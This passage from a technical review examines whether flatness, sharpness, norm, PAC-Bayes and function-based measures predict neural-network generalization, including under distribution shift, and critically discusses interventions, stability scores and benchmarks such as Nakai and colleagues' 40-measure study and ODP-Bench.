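Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue the opposite. They began with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) for a million steps. The relative flatness measure stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply near the point where generalization began. The network's activations had started to form tight clusters, one per answer, before generalization began.

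Han and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone is correlational evidence, so they also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that discouraged clustering by rewarding spread-out activations. The clusters loosened but test accuracy did not change, so in this network, at least, accuracy did not depend on compact clusters. The winners of the prediction contest took such clusters to be a reason for good generalization, but the contest did not include an experiment like this one.

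They then rewarded sharpness by training on

ℓ(w) − c · (relative flatness)

with c = 0.01 for the image networks. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but accuracy on held-out data was lower in all four cases:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, rating film reviews | 44% | 38% |
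| DistilGPT2, rating film reviews | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered to the ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

This test is more direct than most because the loss term targets the measure itself, but it has side effects. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues limited the norm of the last layer's weights to 50 and fixed the length of h at 1. The formula they used in training multiplies the squares of these two numbers by an uncertainty term that cannot exceed 0.9 for ten classes, so its maximum is 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. A value of 2,210 means the probabilities in the formula were almost even across the ten classes. The vision transformer's value, 22,213, was similarly close to its maximum of 22,275. The intervention therefore kept the networks' confidence very low, which may have hurt accuracy independently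 of sharpness.

The recovery is also hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began to lower it on a schedule, and added weight decay, and any of these changes could have helped.

The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for the results. A network that labels 60% of new pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%, has generalized to a large extent. With a weaker reward (c = 0.001), relative flatness stayed high and accuracy ended only slightly below 78%. However, tighter limits on the last layer's weights, which cap the sharpness, reduced the damage, and accuracy was about 75% with a limit of 20. This is as expected if sharpness caused the damage, although the limit also changes other things about training.

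### When the training term is not a property of the function

The formula that Han and colleagues used in training is an upper limit on relative flatness that is cheaper to compute. For two classes it is

‖h‖² · (‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) · 2p(1 − p)

The cheaper formula depends on the size of the two sets of weights, while exact relative flatness depends on the difference between them. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that adding the same vector to both w₁ and w₂ changes both classes' scores equally, so the probabilities and the exact measure stay the same, but the cheaper formula's value changes. With h = 1, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2.5, the sum of squares is 22.25. Adding 10 to both weights raises it to 352.25, nearly 16 times as much.

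Training on such a formula can make two networks that give the same answers diverge. Opazo made 45 pairs of such networks, in which one network had been shifted to make the formula's value 100 times larger without changing its answers. After one training step that included the formula, the answers differed in every pair. In pairs of small networks trained on modular subtraction, the two networks disagreed on 15% to 21% of inputs. When Opazo first removed the part of the weights that all classes share, the answers within each pair stayed almost exactly the same.

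The 100-fold shifts are deliberately extreme. In five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part initially inflated the formula's value by only 10% to 12%, and weight decay reduced that further. But rewarding a high value can enlarge the shared part, because increasing it raises the reward without increasing the loss. In five runs with no limit on the shared part, it began to grow out of control by the fourth pass through the data. The limit that Han and colleagues placed on the last layer would have prevented this growth.

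Opazo also repeated the longer experiments. On CIFAR-10, rewarding the formula lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points over five runs, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the reward ended and the optimizer settings changed. The damage and the recovery therefore held up, but the resemblance to grokking held up less well. Grokking requires a network to memorize first and generalize later, and none of the five runs both memorized the training data and fell ten points behind on test pictures. Three only memorized, and two only fell behind. In modular addition, three runs had not generalized by 100,000 steps, and those that had did so too early to count as delayed.

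In another test, Opazo changed only the shared part of the weights during grokking, which kept the formula's value about 100 times higher than in a matched run. In all five pairs, both networks began to generalize at the same step. The easier-to-compute formula therefore has no effect of its own on generalization. It is still unclear whether exact relative flatness has an effect, because the corrected formula's value was more than 100 times larger than the exact measure in the modular addition networks, and training on the exact measure was inconclusive.

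## Training changes that move a measure but not the error

Opazo multiplied a measure by 100 without changing any of the network's answers. This kind of check is called a negative control. Experimenters make a change that should have no effect and see whether the measurement moves anyway. Zhang and Louis (October 2025, revised February 2026) ran such checks on most of the common generalization measures, though they do not use the term. They reason that if a small change in training leaves test error almost unchanged, a measure that captures why networks generalize should hardly move. They call a measure fragile if it moves a lot.

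A measure that never changed would pass every negative control. Zhang and Louis therefore also made the training data harder, which raises test error, and checked whether the measures rose too.

### Optimizer, learning rate and extra training

Path norm is a good test case because it did well on average in both the 2019 and 2020 studies. Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, changing one setting at a time.

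| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Switching from SGD to Adam lowered the path norm by up to six orders of magnitude, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it again, but test error was similar in all three cases.

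A result on linear regression, also by Zhang and Louis, suggests a reason. When many solutions fit the data, the training method determines which one it finds. Suppose it finds the one with the smallest value of (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + …)^(1/p), where p depends on the method, and an analyst then computes the same expression with 1.5 in place of p. As the training set grows, this measured norm keeps moving in one direction if p is 2 but levels off if p is 1.5. Changing the optimizer may affect the path norm of a deep network in a similar way, though the regression result doesn't prove that.

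These changes may not be small. A learning rate of 0.01 is ordinary for SGD but high for Adam, and the 2019 grid used rates 100 times lower for Adam than for SGD. Two networks with the same test error can also misclassify different images, so equal error doesn't guarantee that the function stayed the same. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when the optimizer changes the function, but they argue that large swings at nearly constant error make a measure misleading for everyday comparisons. The path norm results support this.

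A measure can also be checked within a single training run. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training often changes its test error very little, so a sound measure should level off. With SGD, training accuracy reached 100% after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then declined slowly from about 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm, which was 0.01 early in the run, was still rising towards 1 afterwards. Distance from initialization and several PAC-Bayes measures also kept growing under Adam but stayed level under SGD, probably because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's outputs grow, and Adam increases those outputs faster. The margin measure leveled off under both optimizers.

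### A score for instability

To compare measures on one scale, Zhang and Louis define the conditional measure spread (CMS). Take every pair of networks that share an architecture and a dataset and whose test errors differ by at most a fixed tolerance, such as 2 percentage points. If their measure values are C and C′, compute

|ln C − ln C′|

and take the median over all pairs. For two networks with errors of 10% and 11% and values of 40 and 10, the result is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A CMS of 1.39 therefore means that the measure typically differs by a factor of four between networks that are about equally accurate.

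Random seeds alone can cause some of this spread. The excess CMS removes their share by subtracting the median for pairs that differ only in their seed from the median for pairs with different training settings. Negative results count as zero.

Zhang and Louis computed both scores for three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules, with eight seeds for each combination. The table gives medians over the six pairings of architecture and dataset, with a tolerance of 2 points.

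| Measure | CMS | Typical factor | Excess CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise relative to weight size | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Inverse margin | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.70 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.96 | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| Path norm | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.18 |
| Distance from initialization | 1.54 | 4.7 | 1.67 |

The excess can be larger than the CMS because the CMS also includes same-setting pairs, which usually differ little. Products of spectral norms were far less stable than anything in the table because small differences multiply across dozens of layers. With a tolerance of 1 point, their CMS was about 65, a factor of roughly 10²⁸.

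The score is flawed for measures used only to rank networks, because squaring a measure doubles its CMS without changing the ranking. The score also ignores how much a measure varies between good and bad networks. A threefold spread among networks with equal error would make a measure unreliable if it varies only fivefold overall, but would hardly matter if it varies by a factor of a million. Parameter count gets a perfect score only because none of these training settings can change it. Zhang and Louis make the same point about parameter count and regard stability as necessary but not sufficient.

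### Two training runs with one function

The errors of the networks compared so far were only similar. Zhang and Louis also prove a result that allows a much cleaner control, in which the size of the weights changes while the function stays exactly the same.

It applies to scale-invariant networks, in which multiplying all the weights by any positive number c leaves every output unchanged. Batch normalization and similar layers make many modern networks nearly scale-invariant. Multiplying the weights by c stretches the loss surface, so the gradient at cw is the gradient g at w divided by c. If the learning rate at w is η, a learning rate of c²η at cw gives

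cw − c²η · (g/c) = c(w − ηg)

The larger network takes the same step, only c times longer, and still computes the same function as the smaller one.

Zhang and Louis extend this to whole training runs, building on Li and Arora (2019). One run has a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ. In the other, the learning rate grows by a factor of 1/α² at every step, with α slightly below 1, and the weight decay changes to match. After t steps, the second run's weights are exactly 1/α^t times the first run's, so the two networks give identical answers throughout training. The proof also covers momentum. Without momentum, α can be as low as 1 − ηλ, and at that value the second run needs no weight decay.

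With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that lowest value is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the second run's weights are about 148 times as large as the first run's and its learning rate has grown by a factor of about 22,000, but the two runs have the same test error.

Both networks here come from actual training runs, not from rescaling a network by hand. The result also rules out a possibility that the other controls leave open. When the optimizer changes, a measure could affect the error while another property cancels its effect, as S and T could in the earlier example. If the function is identical, there is no effect to cancel, so the overall size of the weights has no influence of its own on the error of a scale-invariant network.

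Zhang and Louis trained fully connected scale-invariant networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with faster and faster growth in the learning rate. Path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed close to 10%.

The result counts against measures that use raw weight size, but not against every measure of the weights. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalization into the weights before computing their measures. The folded weights don't change when the raw weights grow, so measures computed from them should largely avoid this problem.

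### Measures that miss harder data

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with SGD on 10,000 images from a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, corrupting a growing share of the labels. Whether the path norm rose or fell with label corruption depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, it lay between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as corruption increased, while at 0.1 it was close to zero and rose.

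The PAC-Bayes measure was less erratic, but it changed more with the optimizer than with label corruption. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, corruption raised it from about 3.6 to 4.7. With SGD at the same rate, it stayed between 12 and 13.

It also failed to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. ResNet-50 makes the fewest errors on MNIST, more on Fashion-MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10, and its error also falls fastest on MNIST as the training set grows. The PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value on all three datasets at every training set size, with either optimizer. Its formula suggests why:

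√[ (‖w‖²/4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n ]

n is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and σ is how much random noise in its weights the network tolerates. When the measure is 3.6 and n is 10,000, the logarithm and the 10 together contribute less than a thousandth of the sum in the numerator, so the measure is almost exactly ‖w‖/(2σ√n). The labels can affect it only through ‖w‖ and σ. If two datasets lead to networks with the same ratio of weight size to noise tolerance, the measure is the same for both, however much their test errors differ. Zhang and Louis suspect that measures like this one should examine the function the network computes instead of a single setting of its weights.

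A numerically tight bound can fail in a similar way. In 2022, Lotfi and co-workers proposed a bound that is computed after compressing the network. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network made many errors on its training data and that this training error closely followed its test error, which is the main reason the bound was tight. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound's complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set.

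### A bound on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It uses the probability P that a network with random weights would label the whole training set correctly. With high probability, the error rate ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are the small probabilities of failure that the analyst accepts. Suppose that n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.01 and ln(1/P) = 1,000. The right side is then about 0.102, which limits the error to 9.7%. If coin flips decided the labels, P would typically be about 2^(−10,000), since there are that many ways to label 10,000 pictures with two classes. ln(1/P) would be about 6,931, and the limit would rise to 50%, the error rate of guessing. Random weights are more likely to produce simple patterns than arbitrary ones, so the bound is lower for easier data.

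The bound correctly ordered two-class versions of the three datasets and rose steadily with label corruption. It also followed the error when the pictures were scrambled. Shuffling the pixels of every training and test picture in the same way gives a fully connected network an equivalent task. Its error on two-class MNIST stayed near 3%, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. When each picture was shuffled independently, which removed any usable pattern, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. With these independent shuffles, the path norm ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 depending on the optimizer and stopping rule, and some of its values were lower than on unshuffled pictures.

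The bound's stability limits its use as a predictor. P depends on the architecture and the training data but not on the trained weights, so it is not an internal signal by the definition used here. In the 2019 grid, P could have helped to compare depths and widths, but it would have had the same value for every learning rate, batch size and optimizer. It also can't distinguish two networks with the same architecture and training data, even if one generalizes much better.

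The bound has further limits, and Zhang and Louis call it "a calibration tool, not an oracle". P is far too small to measure directly, so researchers estimate it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network. The estimate leaves out feature learning, the way a finite network adapts its internal representations to the data. The guarantee also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training set, which is not necessarily the one that training finds.

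### Rényi sharpness

Some researchers have instead tried to repair measures of the trained weights. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a kind of sharpness that depends on how unevenly curvature is spread over directions, not on how large it is. For one layer, take the Hessian's eigenvalues λᵢ and divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. Then

Rényi sharpness = ln(p₁^q + p₂^q + …) / (q − 1)

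where the analyst chooses the order q, any positive number except 1. With q = 2, curvatures of 10 and 2 have shares of 5/6 and 1/6 and a Rényi sharpness of −0.33. Curvatures of 6 and 6 give −0.69, which counts as flatter, though the sum is the same. Curvatures of 1,000 and 200 again give −0.33.

Rescaling between layers multiplies all the curvatures within a layer by the same number, so it doesn't affect the measure. The same is true of the growing weights in the learning-rate equivalence. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025), which first appeared as a preprint before the audit, similarly treats invariance as necessary but not a guarantee of correlation with generalization.

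Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay within each architecture. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kendall's tau between the generalization gap and the Rényi sharpness of a single layer was between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the layer. For nine other measures, including the Hessian's trace and several kinds of sharpness, tau was between −0.25 and 0.20. These measures sometimes had a higher tau in other settings, reaching 0.49 for ResNet-34.

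These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the order q that gave the highest correlation on the same networks. The researchers had a rule that predicted from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution whether q should be above or below 1, and it agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They also searched over 13 perturbation sizes for some of the competing measures. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a fairer test would use new networks with q fixed in advance.

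The correlations come from changing training settings, which could affect both Rényi sharpness and generalization without one causing the other. The paper also tests an intervention, a training method that penalizes an approximation of Rényi sharpness. On TinyImageNet it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for SAM and 59.6% for SGD, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10 its lead over SAM was at most 0.3 points. But the approximation replaces curvatures with squared gradients, and Opazo's results show that training on a substitute can have effects unrelated to the measure it stands for. The gains are therefore good evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that Rényi sharpness itself affects generalization.

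### Sharpness and complexity together

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) examines an older idea from PAC-Bayes theory, that generalization depends on sharpness and complexity together. The 2019 study had tested formulas that merge the two into one number, with modest scores. Cheng and colleagues suspected that merging them loses information, so they kept them separate and tested all 16 combinations of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures.

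The main score, the contradiction rate, uses only pairs of networks in which one network is lower on both measures. A pair is a contradiction if that network nevertheless has the larger generalization gap, and the rate is the share of these pairs that are contradictions.

The researchers trained at least 48 networks for each combination of architecture, optimizer and dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left between 24 and 58 per combination. One of the best pairs of measures was the average rise in loss when large random noise is added to the weights (with a standard deviation half of each weight's size) and the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. The table gives the share of wrong predictions for networks trained with SGD.

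| Networks | Sharpness alone | Function norm alone | When both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |

The last column leaves out every pair on which the measures disagree, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. Suppose two measures are each wrong on 20% of pairs, independently. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and the contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%. They make no joint prediction for the other 32%, and flipping a coin for those pairs would bring the overall error back to 20%.

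A linear regression on all the networks avoids this problem. For VGG-13, sharpness alone accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap, function norm alone for 30%, and the two together for 97%, so the two measures contain different information. Using large noise mattered more than the exact definition of sharpness. For ResNet-18 without batch normalization, replacing the Hessian's trace with its large-noise version cut the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4% when the complexity measure was the norm of the weights.

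No combination worked well for WideResNet without batch normalization, where the lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%. How well path norm worked again depended on the training conditions. By itself, it was wrong on 8.3% of pairs for ResNet-18 with batch normalization, but on 39.1% without batch normalization.

All of this evidence is correlational, because Cheng and colleagues changed training settings rather than changing sharpness or complexity directly. They also distinguish explaining differences between trained networks from finding a useful training penalty.

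Their gap, like the one in the Rényi study, is a difference in loss, not in error rate. Doubling all of a network's outputs leaves every answer the same, but it doubles the function norm and increases the loss on confident mistakes. For example, if the wrong class leads by 5 points, the loss on that picture rises from about 5 to about 10. The function norm can therefore follow the gap in loss partly because both reflect the network's confidence, even among networks that make the same number of mistakes.

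## Generalization measures when test data differ from training data

Nearly all the networks in the preceding sections were tested on new data from the same source as their training data. Internal measures would be more useful for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from different conditions, such as scans from another hospital, because held-out test sets predict performance on such data poorly.

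A measure that predicts generalization well when test data resemble the training data may not do so when they differ. Most measures depend only on the trained weights and the training data, so a network's value stays the same whatever the test data. But its error can be low on one kind of shifted data and high on another. Suppose network A recognizes animals mainly by shape and network B mainly by colour, and they do equally well on ordinary photographs. A will probably do better on black-and-white pictures and B on blurred ones. A measure that gives each network a single value cannot rank the two correctly in both cases.

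Confounding adds to the problem because a higher learning rate may lower the error on one kind of data and raise it on another. A measure that only tracks learning rate will then rank the networks in the wrong order on one of the two.

### OOD error, the gap and the drop

Studies of OOD generalization try to predict one of three quantities:

OOD error = error on shifted data

train-to-shifted gap = error on shifted data − error on training data

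clean-to-shifted drop = error on shifted data − error on clean test data

Clean test data come from the same source as the training data. With invented numbers, each quantity favours a different network:

| Network | Training error | Clean test error | OOD error | Train-to-shifted gap | Clean-to-shifted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 30% | 30 points | 22 points |
| B | 10% | 16% | 36% | 26 points | 20 points |
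| C | 0% | 20% | 34% | 34 points | 14 points |

A is at least as accurate as the other networks on all three datasets. B has the smallest gap because it fitted its training data badly, and C has the smallest drop because it was already poor on clean data. Compared with choosing A, minimizing the gap would lose six points of accuracy on shifted data, and minimizing the drop would lose four.

The train-to-shifted gap is the sum of the ordinary generalization gap and the clean-to-shifted drop (8 + 22 = 30 for A). A measure can therefore correlate with the train-to-shifted gap just by tracking the ordinary gap, even if it contains no information about the shift.

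### Sharpness in transformers

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of sharpness on transformers, examining whether it predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) error. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which limits the change to each weight relative to its size. They calculated it both on the raw outputs and on outputs rescaled to a standard spread, because a network can look flatter just by being more confident. Within each experiment, they compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples.

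The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With rescaled outputs, sharpness separated models trained with dropout and random layer-skipping from those trained without, but the two clusters did not differ correspondingly in test error. Within each cluster, models with more weight decay usually made fewer errors on sketches, artworks and deliberately difficult photographs, but sharpness did not reflect this. With raw outputs, the flattest models tended to have the highest error on both clean and shifted images.

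The next group started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a far larger set of images than ImageNet. It comprised the base model and 71 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the best models on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On all three shifted datasets, flatter models consistently did worse. Learning rate offers an explanation, because copies fine-tuned at higher rates were flatter and also made more errors on shifted pictures:

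```
lower sharpness ← higher learning rate → higher OOD error
```

Andriushchenko and colleagues reason that a small learning rate preserves more of the features CLIP had already learned, and that those features are more robust to distribution shifts. A residual network trained from scratch has no such features to preserve, and a higher learning rate often lowers its error. Because a higher learning rate also leads to flatter solutions, flatness then looks beneficial. The experiment did not change sharpness directly, so it can't rule out an effect of sharpness itself, but a fork, in which learning rate affects both sharpness and error, accounts for both directions of the correlation.

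The third group consisted of 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed between copies, so training settings could not create a correlation between sharpness and error. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one set of pairs designed to defeat guessing from shared words. Despite this wide range, sharpness and error were almost uncorrelated, with Kendall's tau no higher than 0.04 and sometimes slightly negative.

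Transformers, large datasets or incomplete training might each have caused these failures. To check, the researchers trained 200 residual networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, tau was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with the other, a reversal like the one Martin and Mahoney found in the contest data. Tau was as low as −0.68 for the transformers. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images. In both architectures, sharpness fell as learning rate rose, whether or not a higher rate improved generalization.

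Andriushchenko and colleagues also doubt that any single definition of sharpness could work for all data. They analysed a model that predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) have average-case sharpness of 3 and 4.5, but worst-case sharpness of 3 and 1.5, so the first solution is flatter by one definition and the second by the other. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter and the maximum is better if they all matter about equally, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the data.

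### Forty measures on corrupted pictures

Nakai and colleagues extended the test from sharpness to 40 measures. They trained about 13,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each, using a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and the older Network in Network (NiN) design. They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and seed, and for NiN also the depth and width. The shifted data were CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which has sequences of slightly altered frames.

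The benchmark has three stages. In the correlation stage, the researchers calculated the granulated Kendall score Ψ for every measure. Ψ compares networks that differ in one setting. The table gives the average Ψ for each family, first for the ordinary generalization gap and then for the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-C.

| Family | Three-layer network | Residual network | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|
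| Sharpness (12 measures) | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.10 | −0.02 → 0.17 |
| Optimization (5) | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.11 | −0.09 → 0.24 |
| Calibration (5) | −0.01 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.09 | −0.02 → 0.36 |
| Information criteria (3) | −0.03 → 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.06 | −0.09 → 0.13 |
| Norms and margins (10) | −0.06 → 0.00 | 0.07 → 0.03 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Size and output statistics (5) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 | −0.01 → −0.11 |

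Calibration measures compare a network's confidence with how often it is right. For NiN, they carried almost no information about the generalization gap on clean test data, but on corrupted images they correctly ranked about 68% of pairs of networks that differed in one setting. For the other two architectures, most scores were little better than guessing. NiN's result may partly reflect its different grid of settings.

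The choice of target matters as much as the choice of architecture. For the residual networks, the pooled Kendall's tau on CIFAR-10-C was:

| Measure | Ordinary gap | Train-to-shifted gap | Clean-to-shifted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.58 | −0.08 | 0.59 |

Sharper residual networks had larger gaps between training and corrupted test images, but only because their gaps between training and ordinary test images were larger. They lost less accuracy when the test images were corrupted, perhaps because their accuracy was already lower. Distance from initialization was related in opposite directions to the ordinary gap and to the drop from corruption, so the two nearly cancelled out in the total gap. In the other two architectures, sharpness correlated positively with the drop (tau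 of 0.24 and 0.30), so the negative relationship in residual networks is not general.

The second stage examined sign-errors, the share of pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong direction. The type of test data mattered, as did the difference between learning rate and weight decay described earlier. When only weight decay varied, the average score for the trace of the Hessian was −0.24 for the ordinary gap and 0.20 for the gap on corrupted pictures, so an experimenter who had learned to read this measure from clean data would have misjudged its direction on corrupted pictures.

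### Choosing a network before the shift

In the third stage, each measure had to choose one network from a set with the same architecture, before anyone looked at results on shifted pictures. The score is the normalized regret,

(gap of the chosen network − smallest gap in the set) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

If the gaps range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 23, the regret is 3/20 = 0.15. The main analysis used 26 sets and included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, about three quarters of the total. Nakai and colleagues repeated the analysis without that limit.

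| Basis for the choice | Regret with the loss limit | Regret without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from initialization | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation pictures | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.581 | 0.328 |
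| Distance from initialization | 0.753 | 0.590 |

The input-gradient norm measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the image, so a link with corruption is plausible, but its lead over validation accuracy is small. With the loss limit, the 95% interval is 0.084 to 0.188 for the best measure and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy. The best measure also benefits from luck because it was selected from 40, whereas the baseline was fixed in advance. Most of the lead came from CIFAR-10-P. On CIFAR-10-C alone, regret was 0.149 for the best measure and 0.170 for validation accuracy.

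The lead grows without the loss limit, but the gap is then a less useful target, because a network that has barely learned its training data can have a small gap, as network B did. The norm of the weights becomes a much better predictor when such networks are included, probably because they have small weights. The limit largely prevents this. A misclassified picture adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the summed loss, so an average loss of 0.01 allows at most 1.4% training errors, and the gap is then within 1.4 percentage points of the OOD error. The left-hand column is therefore the better guide for anyone who wants an accurate network.

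Nakai and colleagues call their rankings exploratory. They do not extend them to natural shifts, larger datasets or transformers, or present them as evidence of causes. They did not fix the loss limit in advance, and training loss is also one of the quantities under test. Their intervals do not account for networks shared between many of the sets. The rankings were also unstable across levels of corruption. None of the five best measures at the mildest level was among the five best at the next, although each level had only four or five sets.

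Using labelled results from one shift to choose a measure for a closely related shift brought no clear benefit. The researchers tested this with two types of random noise. Measures that had done best on CIFAR-10-C gave a regret of 0.196 on CIFAR-10-P, compared with 0.159 for measures chosen by their results on clean pictures. In the other direction, the figures were 0.274 and 0.207. With only ten sets, these differences could be due to chance.

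### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

Several predictors that take less compute use only a model's answers. The simplest is in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts in image classification, OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes this pattern, which is usually called accuracy-on-the-line. A line fitted to some models can then be used to predict OOD accuracy for others. The BERT experiment is an exception, since models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differed by up to 50 points in OOD accuracy.

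Fitting that line requires labelled OOD data. Agreement between models does not, because anyone can count how often two models give the same answer. In a simplified example, one pair of models agrees on 90% of clean pictures and 75% of shifted ones, and another pair on 80% and 60%. Both pairs fit the line

agreement on shifted data = 1.5 × agreement on clean data − 60

If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 88% clean accuracy should have 1.5 × 88 − 60 = 72% on the shifted data.

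A model's confidence can also help predict its accuracy on shifted data. In average thresholded confidence, researchers use labelled clean data to choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. They then use the share of answers above that cutoff on the shifted data as the predicted accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on clean pictures, they choose a cutoff that 90% of its answers exceed. If 74% of its answers on shifted pictures exceed the same cutoff, its predicted accuracy on those pictures is 74%.

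In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method by Spearman's rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking. One of the methods, the dispersion score, is an internal signal. It groups a model's activations on the shifted data by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups are.

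| Shifted data | Confidence | Agreement | Dispersion of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, corrupted pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks, cartoons and toys | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.85 |
| ImageNet-A, pictures that fooled an earlier model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
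| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of one patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

The correlation exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets for confidence, 20 for agreement and seven for dispersion. On artificial corruptions like those in CIFAR-10-C, confidence and agreement are nearly perfect, which sets a high standard for the measures that Nakai and colleagues tested on the same kind of data. Nakai and colleagues did not test either method, and the comparison would not be entirely fair, because confidence and agreement need unlabelled images from the new conditions while most generalization measures need none.

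The methods fail worst when models have learned a misleading shortcut. In the CelebA training data, most blond people are women, so models label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. When Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without such a shortcut, the methods still worked, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

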